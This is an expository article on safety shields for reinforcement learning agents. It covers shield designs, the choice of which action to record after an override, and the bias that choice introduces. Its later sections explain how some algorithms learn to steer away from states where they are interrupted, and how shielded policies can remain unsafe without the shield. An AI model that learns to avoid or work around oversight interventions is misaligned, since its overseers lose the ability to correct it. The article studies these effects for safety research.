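# How safety shields change what reinforcement learning agents learn

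## How a shield works on a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It chooses an action, and its environment responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The agent has to try an action to learn its effect, and if it controls a drone or a car, some actions end in a crash that could hurt someone. Designers can subtract reward for crashes, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties don't guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring and uses only the best actions it has found.

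A safety shield is a component between the agent and its environment that checks each action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The policy outputs the *proposed action*, and the environment receives the *executed action*. A step at which the shield makes the two differ is an *intervention*, or override. In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as speed or torque, engineers use the term *safety filter* for a shield that changes an action only when needed and usually as little as possible. Aerospace engineers use the term *run time assurance* (RTA), as in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

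A shield is meant only for safety, but designers often leave it on during training, when it also changes the data the agent learns from. The next state and the reward both follow from the executed action, which the agent may never have proposed.

### The learning problem

The standard formal setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

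Reinforcement learning algorithms often use two functions to learn a policy. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, so an agent with an accurate Q-function can compare actions before choosing one. *Actor-critic* methods train a policy, called the actor, alongside an estimate of $V$ or $Q$, called the critic, which the algorithm uses to decide how to change the actor.

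Algorithms also differ in which actions they can learn from. *On-policy* methods learn from actions that the current policy, or a very recent version of it, chose. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from actions that something else chose, such as an older policy or a human operator. This distinction matters a lot for shielded agents because the shield can choose some of their actions.

### The original shield and its two positions

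In 2015, Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a reactive system, which continually responds to inputs with outputs, to enforce safety properties while the system runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to learning agents and set the framework that most later work builds on. In this framework, a shield must be correct, meaning that no run violates the safety specification, and it must interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

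A shield's designer supplies a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time, and an *abstraction* of the environment, a coarse finite model that allows for everything the real environment might do. An algorithm turns these into a game between the environment, which picks the worst observations the abstraction permits, and a second player, which picks actions. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the second player can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The *safe action set* contains the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

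Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and, if nothing flows out, the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The game for this tank has 602 states, and their program computed the shield in under a second.

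The conference version describes a shield placed after the agent, and the 2017 preprint also describes one placed before it. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen, forwards it unchanged if it is safe, and replaces it with another if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action.

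The shield's position determines how much of the learning software has to change. A preemptive shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) offer both types in their software library. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, they note that a post-posed shield may bias the learning signal whenever it corrects an action.

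To the agent, the shield and the environment together are another environment. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to argue that any algorithm that converges on an ordinary MDP also converges behind a shield, provided the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing substitute actions stays fixed over time. However, the algorithm converges to a good policy for the environment and shield combined, and the argument does not establish that this policy would be good, or safe, without the shield.

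### Masking, replacement and projection

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sorted 47 published works into three categories by what the shield does to the action, and these categories are still in use.

*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent picks one, as the preemptive shield does. With discrete actions the policy's remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1:

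$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ safe}}\pi(a'|s)} \quad \text{if } a \text{ is safe, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Continuous actions are harder to mask because they can't be listed individually. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for this and proposed a linear rescaling that maps the whole action range into the safe range. In both cases, masking needs a good description of the entire safe action set, because an agent has almost nothing to explore if a test can verify only one or two actions per state.

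*Replacement* lets the agent propose any action and swaps an unsafe one for a safe action that need not resemble it. The substitute may be drawn at random from the set of safe actions or supplied by a failsafe controller, which might brake, for example. When computing the whole set takes too long, only the second option is workable.

*Projection* swaps an unsafe proposal for the closest safe action:

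$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe.}$$

This requires a sensible distance between actions, which speeds and torques have and a menu of "left", "right" and "pick up" may not.

These choices change what the agent experiences. Projection moves all the probability that the policy placed on unsafe actions to the edge of the safe action set, so the agent samples the edge far more often than the interior. A failsafe controller similarly concentrates experience on the failsafe action. Random replacement spreads the probability evenly over the safe actions, which helps the agent explore but makes it harder to exploit what it has learned.

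### Where the safe action set comes from

An action can be harmless now and still make a crash unavoidable later, so every method has to look ahead. Krasowski and colleagues allow the safety test to reject some safe actions, but never to accept an unsafe one. How many safe actions it rejects depends on the method, and a more cautious test gives the agent more interventions to learn from.

*Model checking* suits problems with finitely many states. It computes, for every state and action, the risk of reaching an unsafe state. Pranger and Könighofer define this as

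$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\;p_{\min}(s',h-1),$$

where $P(s'|s,a)$ is the transition probability and $p_{\min}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of ending up in an unsafe state within the remaining $h-1$ steps that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most a threshold, and if no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. The threshold is easy to misread. Könighofer and colleagues give a small MDP in which the probability of failure must stay below 0.1 over four steps, and a policy meets this if it takes a certain risky action at most once. Their shield permits that action at every step, since afterwards the agent *could* always play safe. An agent that takes it every time breaks the overall limit without a single intervention. With a threshold of zero, or with the worst-case game of Alshiekh and colleagues, this gap closes.

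A *backup controller* avoids the need to analyse every state in advance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs, of which model predictive shielding is the simplest. At each update, it simulates the agent's policy for one control interval and then the backup controller for a fixed time. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a region where the backup can keep the system indefinitely, the shield allows the proposed action; otherwise the backup takes over. Because this test checks whether the *backup* could recover, it can reject an action even when the agent's own policy would have carried on safely. A design called gatekeeper reduces this problem by searching for the longest time the agent could stay in control before a safe handover. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the agent act wherever model predictive shielding does,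 and possibly in more states.

A *control barrier function* (CBF) replaces simulation with an inequality. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set, together with the condition

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

in which $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly; at the boundary it may not fall at all. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at distance $d$ metres and its speed $v$ is the action. With $h=d$ and $\alpha(h)=h$ the condition becomes $v\le d$, so 4 metres from the wall the cart may go at 4 metres per second and no faster. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the usual filter, which executes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the inequality. That is a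 projection, and for many physical systems a computer can solve it in real time. Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part, and the safe set that comes with it is often smaller than the largest one possible.

A *predictive filter* plans again at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) introduced it for reinforcement learning in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. In the version Krasowski and colleagues describe, the filter searches for a short sequence of actions that respects all constraints, ends in a known safe region, and starts as close as possible to the action the agent proposed. The filter executes the first action in that sequence. If no such sequence exists at the next step, it continues with the old plan.

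### What the guarantee covers

All these guarantees apply to the agent and the shield together, provided the system starts in a state the shield can keep safe. Alshiekh and colleagues say that unsafe actions may remain part of the final policy and that the shield must therefore stay on after training. An agent with such a policy may show *dependence*, meaning that it needs the shield to be safe or successful.

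The guarantee also holds only while the environment behaves as the shield's model allows. The original shield is computed from a game in which the system wins any run where the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the proof does not cover such runs. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that can keep a car out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make the camera recognise the object ahead. Predictive filters have the same weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail, so they add a recovery mechanism. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which seek formal safety guarantees relative to a model of the world, also use runtime checks of this kind. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) suggests safety filters for dialogue with generative AI.

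### A cart with a speed limit

A very small example is enough to see what all this does to learning. A cart's policy proposes a speed $u$ between 0 and 10. Any speed above 4 is unsafe, in every state, and the shield caps the executed speed at

$$v=\min(u,4).$$

The shield is a projection because it replaces any proposed speed above 4 with 4, the closest safe speed. The reward depends on the cart's actual speed, $v$. In task A the reward is $-(v-3)^2$, so the best speed is 3, which is below the limit. In task B it is $v$, so the agent earns the most by moving at the limit.

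| Proposed speed $u$ | Executed speed $v$ | Reward in task A | Reward in task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

For every $u\ge 4$ the executed speed is 4, so the reward is $-(4-3)^2=-1$ in task A and 4 in task B. Like the reward, the next state depends on $v$, so the returns are also equal, and the true Q-function of the shielded system is constant from 4 to 10. The literature calls this *action aliasing*. An untrained policy that proposes speeds uniformly at random picks one in this range 60% of the time.

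In task A, the agent could earn more by proposing 3 than by staying on the flat stretch, but small changes to a proposal of 8 don't change the reward, so the agent can't tell which direction is better. In task B, the flat stretch is the optimum. Proposals of 4 and 10 earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer 4, which is safe without the shield.

A shield that replaced every unsafe proposal with a full stop would give the agent a reason to stay within the limit, because in task B proposals above 4 would earn 0 while a proposal of exactly 4 would still earn 4. A mask that rescaled proposals to $v=0.4u$ would remove the flat stretch, but the best proposal in task B would then be 10.

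When the agent proposes 9 and the cap holds the cart to 4, it is unclear which number the learning algorithm should record with the reward, and whether an on-policy method can use the 4 at all. It is also unclear how a gradient-based method gets off the flat stretch in task A, and whether a penalty for interventions would help it without spoiling the task. In task B, the agent has every incentive to run at the limit, where small errors in the state or the model matter most. Two agents that have settled on proposing 4 and 10 in task B earn identical rewards until someone removes the shield, after which the first cart stays at 4 and the second speeds up to 10.

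## Which action the agent learns from after an override

Suppose the cart's policy proposes a speed of 7 and the shield holds the cart to 4. The usual record of this step contains the state $s$, an action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The designer can record either 7 or 4 as the action, and can also change the reward or add a second record.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) defines six training configurations that cover most of the options, and uses two algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy. It stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a replay buffer, a memory that it samples from repeatedly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy. It stores a value estimate and the log-probability of the stored action under the current policy instead of the next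 state.

Two of the configurations have no shield. *Baseline* is ordinary training, and *baseline punishment* adds a negative reward whenever the agent violates a safety constraint. A working shield prevents those violations, so the shielded configurations need a different signal. *RTA no punishment* stores the proposed action with the reward that followed, and *RTA punishment* also adds a negative reward $p$ whenever the shield intervenes. *RTA corrected action* stores the executed action instead. The *neural simplex architecture* stores both actions, the executed one with its real outcome and the proposed one with a simulated outcome. Hamilton and colleagues left this last configuration for future work and trained 880 agents in the other five.

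Krasowski and colleagues call the plain proposal *naive*, the executed action *safe action* and the proposal with a penalty *adaption penalty*. They add an option called *both*, which stores the penalised proposal and the executed action as two records. In the table, $a$ is the proposed action, $\tilde a$ is the executed action and hats mark simulated quantities. For the cart, $x$ is the position, each step lasts one unit of time and the penalty is $p=-1$.

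| Option | Record after an override | Action stored for $u=7$ | Reward in task A | Reward in task B | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $(s,a,r,s')$ | 7 | −1 | 4 | $x+4$ |
| Executed action | $(s,\tilde a,r,s')$ | 4 | −1 | 4 | $x+4$ |
| Proposed action with penalty | $(s,a,r+p,s')$ | 7 | −2 | 3 | $x+4$ |
| Both | $(s,a,r+p,s')$ and $(s,\tilde a,r,s')$ | 7 and 4 | −2 and −1 | 3 and 4 | $x+4$ in each |
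| Simulated outcome | $(s,a,\hat r,\hat s')$ and $(s,\tilde a,r,s')$ | 7 and 4 | −16 and −1 | 7 and 4 | $x+7$ and $x+4$ |

There is no settled convention. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists 20 earlier methods that aren't tied to one application. Eight store the agent's proposed action without a penalty (three of these use masks), six add a penalty, and two store the executed action.

### Storing the proposed action

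A record with the proposal in it is an accurate sample from the environment and shield combined. Krasowski and colleagues write out the reward of this combined system for a shield that draws its replacements from a fixed distribution $\pi_r$:

$$r_\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe}\\[4pt] \sum_{\tilde a}\pi_r(\tilde a|s)\,r(s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

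The transition probabilities change in the same way. The lower line doesn't contain $a$, so all unsafe proposals in a state have the same value, which depends only on the shield's substitutes. The cart's behavior at speed 7 therefore doesn't affect the reward for proposing 7. With the cap, proposing 7 earns −1 in task A and 4 in task B. If the shield instead picked a random speed between 0 and 4, proposing 7 would earn −2.33 and 2 on average.

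An unsafe proposal therefore gets the credit for the shield's good result. In task B, the record shows a reward of 4 for proposing 7, which is more than the agent could earn with its safe proposals of 2 or 3. Alshiekh and colleagues don't consider this a problem as long as the shield stays on, because the agent then never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions.

On-policy methods benefit from storing the proposed action. The recorded log-probability then belongs to the action the policy sampled, so the update follows the correct gradient for the combined system.

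### Storing the executed action

A record of the executed action correctly describes how the cart behaves, with or without a shield, because moving at speed 4 did earn the recorded reward and take the cart to the recorded position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a shielded agent's critic on the executed action. An off-policy critic can learn this way because its data doesn't have to come from the current policy.

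But the agent then has no data about its unsafe proposals. Suppose every episode lasts one step, so that the return is just the reward, and the agent keeps a table of values that all start at 0. In task A, the entry for 7 stays at 0 forever, the same value as the entry for 3, the best speed, even though proposing 7 earns −1.

A neural network fills the blank entry by extrapolating from the speeds up to 4. In task A, a critic that had fitted the parabola $-(v-3)^2$ exactly would assign a value of −16 to speed 7, and its slope there would push the policy back towards 3. That slope would be useful, and the proposal's own returns don't provide it because they are flat there. In task B, a critic that had fitted the straight line would assign a value of 7 to speed 7 and push the policy to propose even higher speeds. Real training could push the policy in either direction, since no record ever corrects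 the extrapolation.

Guesses of this kind can also spread into the values of safe actions. An actor-critic method computes its training target for one step from the critic's value for the next action, and if the next action is an unfiltered proposal, the target contains an extrapolated value. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this in SAC by keeping both actions in the buffer and passing the next proposal $a'$ through the filter to get $\tilde a'$. For a step that doesn't end the episode, the target is

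$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s',\tilde a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big].$$

SAC takes the lower estimate of two critics and adds a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping the policy random. The critics take only the filtered action as input, while the bonus uses the probability of the action the policy proposed, because that is the action it drew. Since the critics don't evaluate proposals, the actor's loss includes a penalty for those the filter would have to correct.

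### Why the executed action biases PPO

On-policy methods have a more serious problem. *CommonPower* (2024), which describes a software framework for controlling power grids, notes that under a safety filter the policy that gathers the data differs from the policy that the algorithm is trying to improve. The policy gradient formula requires them to be the same. For policy parameters $\theta$ and the return $G$ that follows an action, it is

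$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,G\big].$$

An action that led to a high return becomes more likely, and it matters that the formula averages over actions drawn from $\pi_\theta$ itself. If every action earns the same return $c$, the policy has nothing to learn, and the formula correctly gives zero:

$$c\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

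Now let the algorithm store executed actions, which occur with probabilities $q(\tilde a|s)$, and still use the policy's log-probability. The same calculation becomes

$$c\sum_{\tilde a}q(\tilde a|s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a|s),$$

which is generally not zero. When $c$ is positive, this update makes the policy imitate the shield's output. When $c$ is negative, it pushes the policy away from the shield's output, which is the safe action.

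Suppose the cart's policy draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is then the stored action minus 6. If the policy draws 7 and the algorithm stores 7, the gradient is $+1$. If the algorithm stores 4 instead, the gradient is $-2$.

In task A the return is −1, so storing 7 moves the mean down by an amount proportional to 1. A draw of 5 moves it up by the same amount, and over many draws these updates nearly cancel, as they should on a flat stretch. Storing 4 moves the mean up by an amount proportional to 2 after every override, away from both the limit and the best speed. In task B the return is 4, so storing 4 moves the mean down by an amount proportional to 8. This happens only because the rewards are positive, although it looks like successful safety training. Adding 10 to every reward in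 task A would reverse the direction of the update, even though the best speed would still be 3.

PPO reduces this bias because it subtracts the critic's estimate of the state's value from the return. If the critic has already learned that the state is worth −1, the difference is zero and the policy doesn't change. The bias remains while the critic is inaccurate, and in any state where an override turns out better or worse than the agent's average.

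PPO's limit on the size of each update doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the new and old probabilities of the stored action, which start out equal whichever action is stored. The policy in the example has a probability density of only 0.054 at speed 4, but the shield makes the cart drive at exactly 4 about 98% of the time. PPO's record of the executed action doesn't capture that difference.

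### Penalties, pairs and simulated outcomes

Storing the proposal with a penalty keeps the log-probability correct but changes the reward. In task B, proposing 7 now earns 3 and proposing 4 still earns 4, so the agent has a reason to propose the speed that is safe without an override. A constant penalty gives proposals of 7 and 10 the same reward. *CommonPower* offers a constant penalty and one equal to the distance between the two actions, which would be 3 for a proposal of 7 and 6 for a proposal of 10. With either penalty, the agent no longer optimises the original task. It also learns to avoid unnecessary interventions, which may be frequent with a cautious shield.

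When the agent learns from *both* actions, the critic is trained on values for the proposed action and the executed one. This suits an off-policy method, which then has data on both sides of the limit. With PPO, the same batch contains a correct update from the penalised proposal and a biased update from the executed action.

The simulated outcome is the only option that records what the unsafe action would have done. It need not add much computation, because a shield that simulates each proposal to check it can also supply the estimate, as Hamilton and colleagues point out. In task A, the simulated reward for 7 is $-(7-3)^2=-16$, which gives the critic the real slope without the agent driving at 7. In task B, however, the simulated reward is 7, so the agent would correctly learn that an unshielded cart earns more by speeding and would have a new reason to propose speeding. The option therefore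 depends on a reward function that penalizes unsafe outcomes, such as the one in Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft-docking task, which subtracts 1 for a crash.

The method also depends on the simulator and, if the episode doesn't end at the simulated next state, on the critic's value for that state. The critic again has to extrapolate, because the shield never lets the agent visit that state. Hamilton and colleagues have so far described the method only for off-policy algorithms. A likely obstacle for on-policy algorithms is that they need the rewards of the steps that follow, and the agent never continues from the simulated state.

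### How the records compare in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared all the options except the simulated outcome on two control tasks. The easier task is to balance an inverted pendulum. The harder one is to hold a simulated quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They tested each option with both random replacement and projection, using the same set of safe states throughout. They trained SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3 (another off-policy actor-critic method) and DQN (an off-policy method that learns a Q-function for discrete actions), each with ten random seeds.

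The table shows the quadrotor results after 200,000 training steps. Each cell gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes with the shield on (closer to 0 is better) and the share of steps on which the shield intervened.

| Shield | Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
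| Replacement | PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| Replacement | TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| Replacement | DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| Replacement | SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| Projection | PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| Projection | PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
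| Projection | TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| Projection | DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Projection | SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |

Storing the executed action gave PPO its worst result in all four rows. The standard deviations of those rewards were at most 0.02, so it failed consistently. With the off-policy algorithms, the best and worst options never differed by more than 0.04. The gradient calculation predicts this pattern. The pendulum was easier, and most combinations reached about −0.07 with no interventions. However, discrete PPO with projection and the executed action scored −0.52 and needed the shield at 28% of steps.

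When training ended, these PPO agents were still proposing unsafe actions at 68% to 86% of steps. Such high intervention rates would be surprising if learning from the executed action taught the agent to imitate the shield. An update that pushes the policy away from the shield's output, as in task A, would produce them, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

The penalty gives the best average result across the five algorithms. With replacement, it averages −0.16, compared with −0.18 for the plain proposal. With projection, the averages are −0.21 and −0.24. These gaps are small, and the plain proposal did slightly better in several rows. PPO's standard deviations are often around 0.1 when it stores proposals, so only its larger differences are informative.

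Krasowski and colleagues also conclude that storing the executed action helps with projection and hurts with replacement. They suggest that replacement moves the action further, to one the policy was less likely to have drawn. This fits the formula for the cart, where the error grows with the distance between the stored action and the policy's mean. But in the final quadrotor results, storing the executed action with projection helps only TD3, DQN and SAC, and PPO does as badly with projection as with replacement. The table better supports their practical advice to use the penalty where possible and store executed actions only with off-policy methods. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found *RTA punishment* the most effective of their shielded configurations.

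### Masked actions get no gradient

With a mask on discrete actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same. If the cart chose among whole-number speeds, the mask would remove 5 to 10, so no record would contain 7.

When a continuous mask rescales every proposal, the designer must still choose whether to store the proposal or the rescaled action. With the rule $v=0.4u$, a proposal of 7 drives the cart at 2.8, and the designer should store 7. If the record contained 2.8, the algorithm would attribute the result to a proposal of 2.8, which would actually drive the cart at 1.12. Krasowski and colleagues warn against storing the transformed action for this reason.

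The algorithm must also use the right probability. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked this out for games, where masks remove moves that the rules forbid, and the mathematics is the same for unsafe actions. A policy network outputs a score, or *logit*, $l_i$ for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities proportional to $e^{l_i}$. The mask replaces each forbidden logit with a huge negative number such as $-10^8$, which makes its probability practically zero. For an allowed action $a$ this leaves

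$$\log\pi_m(a|s)=l_a-\log\sum_{j\text{ safe}}e^{l_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_m(a|s)}{\partial l_k}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_m(a|s) & \text{if } k=a\\ -\pi_m(k|s) & \text{if } k \text{ is another safe action}\\ 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

The last line is zero because the unsafe logit doesn't appear in the expression. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four actions that have equal logits and always earn 1. If the agent draws the first action, the gradient is $(0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25)$ without a mask and $(0.67,-0.33,0,-0.33)$ when a mask removes the third action. They prove that the masked gradient is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, because the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

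When an action is masked in a state, the agent gets no learning signal about it there. The action's logit can still drift, because a neural network uses the same weights for many states and training in other states changes those weights. If someone removed the mask, the agent's rating of the action would depend on this drift.

A mask can also rule out every action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, a 2022 paper that defines its shielded policy by the same rescaling, switches to a default policy when no action is safe. The default policy then chooses the action in place of the agent's policy, so an on-policy method faces the same bias as when it learns from the executed action after any other override.

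Huang and Ontañón also tested a common mistake they call *naive* masking, in which the agent draws from the masked probabilities but the algorithm computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. (Krasowski and colleagues use "naive" for storing the proposed action.) The mistake produces another form of the executed-action bias. In the four-action example, all actions earn the same reward, so the average update should be zero. With the mistake, it is $+0.083$ for each allowed logit and $-0.25$ for the masked one. If the reward were −1, the signs would flip and the agent would learn to favour an action it had never tried.

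One experiment compared naive and correct masking using PPO in a small real-time strategy game in which the agent harvests resources, with four random seeds and four map sizes. The policy changed far more between updates with naive masking than with any other method tested. On the largest map, agents with correct masking needed 18% of the training steps to solve the task, while agents with naive masking needed 49%. On the smallest map, the figures were closer, at 9% and 12%, and the agents with naive masking earned a higher return, 59.61 against 40, because they had learned to cross the map and harvest additional resources there.

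## Which learning algorithms take the shield into account

When a shield's interventions reduce an agent's reward, the agent may learn a policy that takes them into account or the policy that would be best without them. Which one it learns depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the action recorded for training is the one the agent chose or the one the shield substituted.

Researchers first studied this problem for interruptions by people. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximises reward stays indoors. The person only wanted to deal with the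 rain, but the interruptions changed which job gives more reward.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, and leave the environment as it was. In a state $s$ that calls for an interruption with probability $I(s)$, the agent follows

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a|s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s)+(1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a|s),$$

where $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping, and $\theta_t$ limits how often interruptions take effect. They call an algorithm *safely interruptible* if the policy $\pi$ that it learns under interruptions approaches the optimal policy for a world without them.

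They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, doesn't. Both keep a table of Q-values and, after each step, move the entry for the executed action towards a target. Q-learning's target is $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which uses the highest entry for the next state. Sarsa's target is $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the agent actually executes next.

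A small example from their proof shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. In state $s_1$, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0. With $\gamma=0.5$ and no interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth 2 and always choosing $b$ is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, choosing $a$ in $s_1$ is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still prefers $a$ because its target uses the highest action value in $s_2$, even when the agent is forced to take $b$ there. Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so it learns to choose $b$ in $s_1$ and avoid $s_2$, where interruptions happen.

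Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. The modified version, *Safe Sarsa*, computes its update target using a next action $a'$ sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

### The modified-action Markov decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis from interruptions to almost any kind of override. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* (MAMDP) adds one component to an ordinary MDP, a function

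$$P_A(a\,|\,\pi,s),$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is the executed action in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual policy* and the resulting distribution of executed actions the *empirical policy*. Without a shield the two are equal. With the cart's speed limit, $P_A$ moves all the probability that the policy gives to speeds above 4 onto speed 4. With a mask, $P_A$ is simply the masked policy.

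Because $P_A$ takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who looks inside the agent's neural network, or who simulates the agent in one situation before letting it act in another. Langlois and Everitt use the same model to describe damaged motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware.

Langlois and Everitt consider four standard objectives for learning algorithms, all of which lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP. They show that these objectives can lead to different policies in a MAMDP.

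*Reward maximisation* means finding the policy with the highest expected return, counting the rewards that follow the executed actions. Evolution strategies do this directly by trying many variants of a policy and shifting towards those with the highest total reward, using no other information about the environment. The best policy under this objective is by definition the best one for the shielded system.

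The other three objectives build on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of what comes next:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\text{next value}\big].$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, and the policy picks the action with the highest $Q$. The objectives differ only in the next value.

| Objective | Next value | Algorithm | Overrides that the learned policy accounts for |
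|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | $\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',a')$ | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | $\mathbb E_{a'\sim P_A(\pi,s')}\,Q(s',a')$ | Empirical Sarsa | Later steps only |
| Reward maximisation | Not used | Evolution strategies | All |

$P_A$ doesn't appear in the top two rows. The reward $R(s,a)$ and the next state describe what an executed action does, which is the same with or without a shield. These equations therefore have the same form and solution as they would without a shield. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it draws $a'$ from the current policy, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Being on-policy or off-policy therefore doesn't determine whether an algorithm adapts, although *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had explained the difference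 that way.

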